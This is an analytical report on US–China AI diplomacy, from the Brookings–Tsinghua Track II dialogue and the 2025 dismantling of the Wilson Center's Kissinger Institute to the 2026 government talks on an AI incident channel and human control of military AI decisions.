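American and Chinese experts had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons before their presidents did. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Several participants explained how the dialogue worked at a public Brookings webinar in January 2025, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

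The idea came out of a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019. After a session on AI, Brookings approached the head of the Tsinghua centre, a former vice foreign minister, and the first round followed three months later. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave the usual reason for such a channel, which is that governments might not be ready to discuss AI directly, so scholars should talk first to prepare for government discussions.

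By the time of the webinar, the two teams had held eleven rounds. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, led the Americans. His team included Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings and later ran an industry body for AI safety, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. Xiao could draw on more than twenty Chinese experts, though not all of them attended every round. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the work. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest founded Minderoo.

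The teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and at first they kept the meetings quiet. Meserole said they published nothing for a few years, which let people talk without worrying how their words would look at home. He also credited the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings. The members already knew one another when the pandemic forced the group online.

Before the first rounds, the two sides exchanged memos explaining how each understood particular issues. Meserole thought the most valuable ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts do not know how military AI can go wrong, they will expect China to deploy unsafe systems early and will feel pressure to cut their own testing to keep up. Chinese officers can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side understands the dangers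 removes one reason to rush, although a government may still decide to accept a risk it understands.

Schneider's scenarios dealt with situations that were awkward to discuss directly. The early ones were simple, such as the accidental use of a conventional weapon guided by AI, and later ones covered disinformation and the link between AI and nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so neither team had to defend its own government. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team, working out how a mistake by an AI system might escalate a conventional war. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between their choices showed what each feared most.

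The participants also found that they were using the same terms in different senses, so they began a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions that agencies in each country had already published, so that a negotiator could see what the other side would mean by a word, and did not try to write common ones. Xiao said they were encouraged by the example of the five official nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

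The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed the results shortly before the Geneva meeting. Both teams held that weapons using AI should comply with the laws of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The first two points are loose enough that either government could accept them without changing any weapons. The third is more definite, and the presidents endorsed it in Lima about six months later.

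It is uncertain whether the dialogue led to the Lima statement. Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but did not say that they had taken it from his group. Forrest went further and traced the agreement to the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the teams did not publish the glossary until August 2024 and the principle does not depend on it. The dialogue could have influenced the statement, since it came first and Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, would have known whom to tell. But officials could also have reached the idea without help, because it requires very little of either government. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the dialogue showed American officials in advance that Chinese experts would accept the principle.

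Xiao claimed less for the dialogue than Forrest did. She thought it had built understanding among the experts, but that political tension had limited its progress and each new round of sanctions made meetings harder. The teams also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, observed that the Chinese were more doubtful about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, said that many Chinese researchers and companies concentrated on practical applications instead. Kissinger thought his proposal was urgent because machines might soon set their own objectives, so anyone who doubts this has much less reason to hurry.

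Another dialogue suggests that some Chinese experts later came to share the worry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs unofficial talks on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials, academics and people from industry attended the eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. In the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), both delegations asked their governments to set up a high-level dialogue on "loss of control" that would include leading laboratories and safety experts. They also recommended that the two countries promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. These were different people from the Tsinghua team, so the comparison is only suggestive.

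The delegations also had trouble with vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who offers talks on AI safety may have a broader subject in mind than the American who accepts.

### The institute's place among these efforts

The Kissinger Institute had some of what it needed to run a US–China dialogue on AI. Its name was respected in Beijing, Daly spoke Mandarin, and it had worked with Chinese partners on surveys and scholarly exchange. There is no sign that it had technical experts on staff, a Chinese partner for AI or a donor who wanted to fund such work, all of which Brookings had.

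There is also no evidence that the institute ran or joined an AI dialogue with Chinese partners. Public silence alone does not rule one out, since Brookings and Tsinghua did not publicly mention theirs for years. But in March 2024, when Congress was considering the Wilson Center's budget, the center had strong reason to impress lawmakers, and none of the dialogues it credited to the institute was on AI.

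Most of the institute's visible work was public and addressed to Americans. For example, the Wilson Center's *U.S.-China Relations* describes a talk the institute hosted by the journalist John Pomfret on his history of relations between the two countries since 1776. Daly also commented on summits. In *Biden-Xi Summit in Review and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, a Wilson Center recording apparently from 2021, he discussed what Xi's rising status in the Communist Party might mean for its crackdowns on society and business.

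Public programs such as book talks have a different purpose from Track II. Schneider's games needed a closed room and the same participants year after year, while a book talk is a single event open to anyone. A public program can teach a congressional aide about China, but it doesn't let participants learn privately what a Chinese strategist would accept. It can still help later negotiations if officials come to them with a better idea of how Beijing thinks, though that benefit is almost impossible to measure.

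The best evidence that the institute influenced policy concerns Chinese political influence abroad, not AI. Daly listed his work on the subject in his 2026 testimony. In 2017 he published *Magic Weapons*, the New Zealand scholar Anne-Marie Brady's study of China's influence operations under Xi, on the Wilson Center's website. The next year he guided a younger researcher's study of Chinese interference in American higher education and wrote a chapter on Chinese efforts to influence local governments for a Hoover Institution report. In 2023 he worked on a National Academies report, ordered by Congress, on foreign-funded language institutes on American campuses.

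The National Academies report gave Daly a direct route to lawmakers. Much of the work on the list warned Americans about the Chinese state, which complicates the early charge that the institute would serve Chinese propaganda. But the list is better evidence of access and effort than of effect. Daly said that universities had since become far more careful. He credited the universities and the government together, and did not claim that his own work had caused the change.

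He was testifying about campuses and had little reason to mention any work on AI, so its absence from the list doesn't by itself show that the institute did none. But no official or participant is known to have connected the institute with the AI talks at Woodside, Geneva or Lima, even loosely, as Kahl did with his own dialogue and the Lima statement.

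## The 2025 cuts and the return of AI talks in 2026

The Kissinger Institute lost its programming thirteen months before the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI. The institute was cut as part of a domestic campaign to shrink the federal government, in which China policy played no known part. The talks came out of a series of meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi.

### The order and the closure

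On 14 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order to shrink the Wilson Center and six other bodies, including the agency that oversees Voice of America and the one that supports museums and libraries. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), told each body to eliminate its "non-statutory components and functions", meaning anything that no act of Congress requires, as far as the law allowed. Each also had to cut its required work to the legal minimum. The head of each body had seven days to tell the White House budget office which functions the law required, and the office was to reject funding requests that went beyond the order.

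Congress chartered the Center by statute, which a president cannot repeal by order, so Trump could shrink the Center but not abolish it. The charter did not protect the Kissinger Institute, which the Center itself had set up. Private funding did not protect the institute either, because the order covered every function that the law did not require, whoever paid for it.

*Trump orders cuts to DC think tank* (Bravender, 2025) reported that the White House presented the cuts as a way to "drain the swamp" and end programs without measurable results. In a statement quoted in the Tampa Free Press' *Trump Admin Moves To Shutter Another Taxpayer-Funded Think Tank*, the administration counted the Center among "useless agencies" and cited better stewardship of taxpayers' money. A body like the institute cannot easily answer the complaint about results, because it is hard to measure whether an official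 understands China better after a lecture, but for the same reason nobody had shown its work to be useless. The argument about taxpayers' money applies to only part of the Center's spending, since in 2023 more of it came from other sources than from the federal appropriation.

On Monday 31 March, four members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, entered the Wilson Center's offices and began taking over its systems, according to *Workers at Wilson Center Put on Leave as Trump Seeks Shutdown* (2025), a New York Times report. The Center's president, Mark Green, a former Republican congressman, resigned the next day, voluntarily according to a White House official. By Thursday the administration had put about 130 employees on paid leave. A meeting of conservation experts on wildlife trafficking in Latin America, due at the Center that day, never took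 place, and the Center's fellows received termination notices, as Bravender (2025) reported in *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank*.

Five people stayed: a president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. The charter requires those five posts, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*, which relied on the Times. On 7 April the Wilson Center (2025) told its members that it was complying with the order and would not continue its planned programming. It would keep "a few fellowships" to meet its legal duty to produce scholarship that informs public policy. The Center thus treated fellows' research as legally required and standing programs, with their own directors and events, as optional.

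Supporters of the Center were shocked. High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order* reported that researchers feared for its digital archives, especially the Cold War documents that scholars around the world use. A person familiar with the Center told the Times that it would return private donations, but it was unclear what would happen to the endowment. The fate of this private money probably mattered more to the Kissinger Institute than the loss of federal funds, because the institute seems to have relied largely on gifts.

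Other organisations hurt by the order sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse links the order to cases involving Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia. The institute probably could not have sued in its own name because it was a program of the Center, whose new management was carrying out the order.

Moving elsewhere was another option, and supporters of the Center's Canada Institute, a sister program, considered it. In the week after the order, Bruce Heyman, a former American ambassador to Canada, hoped to save the institute and said he would explore alternatives if the White House did not relent. Maher reports in *Canada Institute scrambles to survive* that Heyman thought Canadian governments or companies might pay. Laura Dawson, a former director of the institute, agreed that money could be found, but she thought the institute's greatest value came from being inside the Wilson Center,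 between the White House and the Capitol, which would be very hard to copy.

The Kissinger Institute would have had a harder time finding new backers. Its obvious foreign sponsors were Chinese, and by 2025 money from Chinese state companies would have ruined its credibility in Washington. No one is known to have tried to move the institute as a unit.

### What remains of the institute

No formal notice of the institute's dissolution is known, so it may still exist on paper, but it has no visible staff or program. A March 2026 copy of the Wilson Center's *Leadership* page listed neither the institute nor the director of any regional program. The page was partly out of date, since it still listed Carla Hayden as Librarian of Congress ten months after Trump dismissed her. But it named Green's successor and several new trustees, and a working institute would probably have appeared somewhere on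 the Center's site.

The Wilson Center's *Robert Daly* now lists Daly as the institute's "Former Director", though Wikipedia and some old copies of the Center's pages still list him as director. Some of the institute's material was still online in late 2025, but it is unclear where its internal records are.

Daly went back to the University of Maryland, where he had worked before he joined the Center. The university describes him as the first director of the China and the United States Program in its School of Public Policy, and says he was at the Kissinger Institute from 2013 to 2025. He is also a senior fellow at the Asia Society. His fullest known statement on AI since he left the institute is his Senate testimony of March 2026.

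Daly is also still a director of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the New York non-profit behind one of the unofficial dialogues that covered loss of control over AI. The position kept him close to people in those discussions, though it does not show that he took part himself.

The Wilson Center later grew beyond five people. By March 2026 Natasha Jacome, who had replaced Green, led a staff that included a vice president for programs, a chief financial officer and a director of congressional relations. David Mansdoerfer was acting chair of the trustees, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, still had a seat on the board. Later announcements show a modest recovery, built on fellowships. The center appointed eight distinguished and visiting fellows, including a retired Space Force general and Michael Frank, an expert on the geopolitics of AI, and was recruiting research fellows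 for 2027–28. It also began a fellowship partnership with Pepperdine University, whose first subject is sports diplomacy around the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles.

"Minimum statutory functions" therefore turned out to be open to broad interpretation. If the Center's legal mandate allows it to support research on sports diplomacy, it could probably support a fellow on China too, though a single fellow would still be much less than a standing institute.

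### Beijing, May 2026

The official AI talks had also lapsed after Biden left office, and under Trump the two governments dealt mostly with chips and export controls.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The White House had not yet announced the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which collected American officials' comments from interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" on AI, but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

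The early measures against the spread of nuclear weapons that Kissinger and Allison admired had a similar aim. The comparison is weaker for models that anyone can download, which many Chinese companies publish. Keeping such models from criminals would mean not publishing them, which would hurt China's industry more than America's. During Trump's visit, Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supported exchanges on testing and incident reports but warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

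Her views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion around the summit. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter, but the first known exchange came after four months.

### An incident channel

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

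The presidents endorsed this in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts the two governments published on 25 and 26 September. Both texts describe a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents. They also refer to the "next exchange", due in November, which implies that the governments counted the New York meeting as the first.

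The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese text calls it AI. Trump prefers the new term because he dislikes "artificial". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government did not adopt it in its own English account. The difference may be harmless, since both sides appear to mean AI in general. But researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, so an American official who reports an "SI incident" will have to make clear that he means an existing system. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had begun its glossary to prevent such confusion.

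In May, Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who helped lead that group, had given a good reason for a channel. A malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If an AI agent from one country damaged a power company's computers in the other, the second government would have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. A prompt message from the first government could prevent retaliation.

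The message would have to be believable, though, because a government that *had* ordered the attack could send the same one. The two sides would trust such messages more if they already knew how each other's models fail and had exchanged reports about smaller incidents. Reporting an incident also exposes a weakness in the sender's technology, so each government will be tempted to stay silent about anything the other has not noticed. Kissinger pointed to the same incentive for secrecy in 2019.

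In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the negotiators still had to settle. They needed to define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short, so the details would wait until November.

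Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November that the dialogue would cover a direct alert channel and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The presidents have agreed to create the channel, but there is no public evidence that it is working.

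### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. On his return, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be a larger result than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons.

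The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for Lima, where both governments published the same point. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's view, not as an agreement. Bessent's wording also shifted within one interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The second phrase would not cover a drone that chooses a single target, though the first would. Until the governments publish a text, it is safer to treat the agreement as Bessent's description of a conversation.

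The dispute over chips continued alongside the talks, as it had in 2024. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition did not affect the military understanding. Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

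He Lifeng and Bessent are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and they also handle the trade relationship, so they are better placed to reach an agreement if their presidents want one. But AI safety now shares an agenda with tariffs and farm exports, and either side could withhold cooperation on it to gain something else. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

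It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and no known later report confirms that it happened. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Who advised, and what is missing

Much of the outside advice came from people who already worked on AI. In China they included Xiao and her colleague Sun Chenghao, who wanted to bring other nuclear powers into the Lima principle and add detailed rules for assessing risk. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. In the United States, Brookings held a discussion in October on practical steps for the dialogue, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written as the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy,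 analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, welcomed the idea of regular contact before an emergency. The institute is a non-profit that also works on crisis communications between nuclear powers.

None of these bodies is known to have written the governments' terms. Xiao recommended a communication mechanism for AI incidents four months before the presidents agreed to one, but hotlines are an old idea and officials did not need her to suggest one.

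The closure of the Kissinger Institute probably did little harm to the AI talks, though nobody has measured its effects. The talks resumed without the institute, and the organisations that had already been discussing AI with Chinese experts were still at work.

The cuts more likely weakened Washington's general knowledge of China. The institute hosted speakers from China near Congress, sometimes in Chinese, and helped run a dialogue on preserving scholarly exchange. Daly took his experience to Maryland and can still testify, but he no longer has the institute's platform. Other Washington think tanks also invite speakers from China, so they have probably filled part of the gap. It is unclear whether anyone has taken over the dialogue on scholarly exchange.
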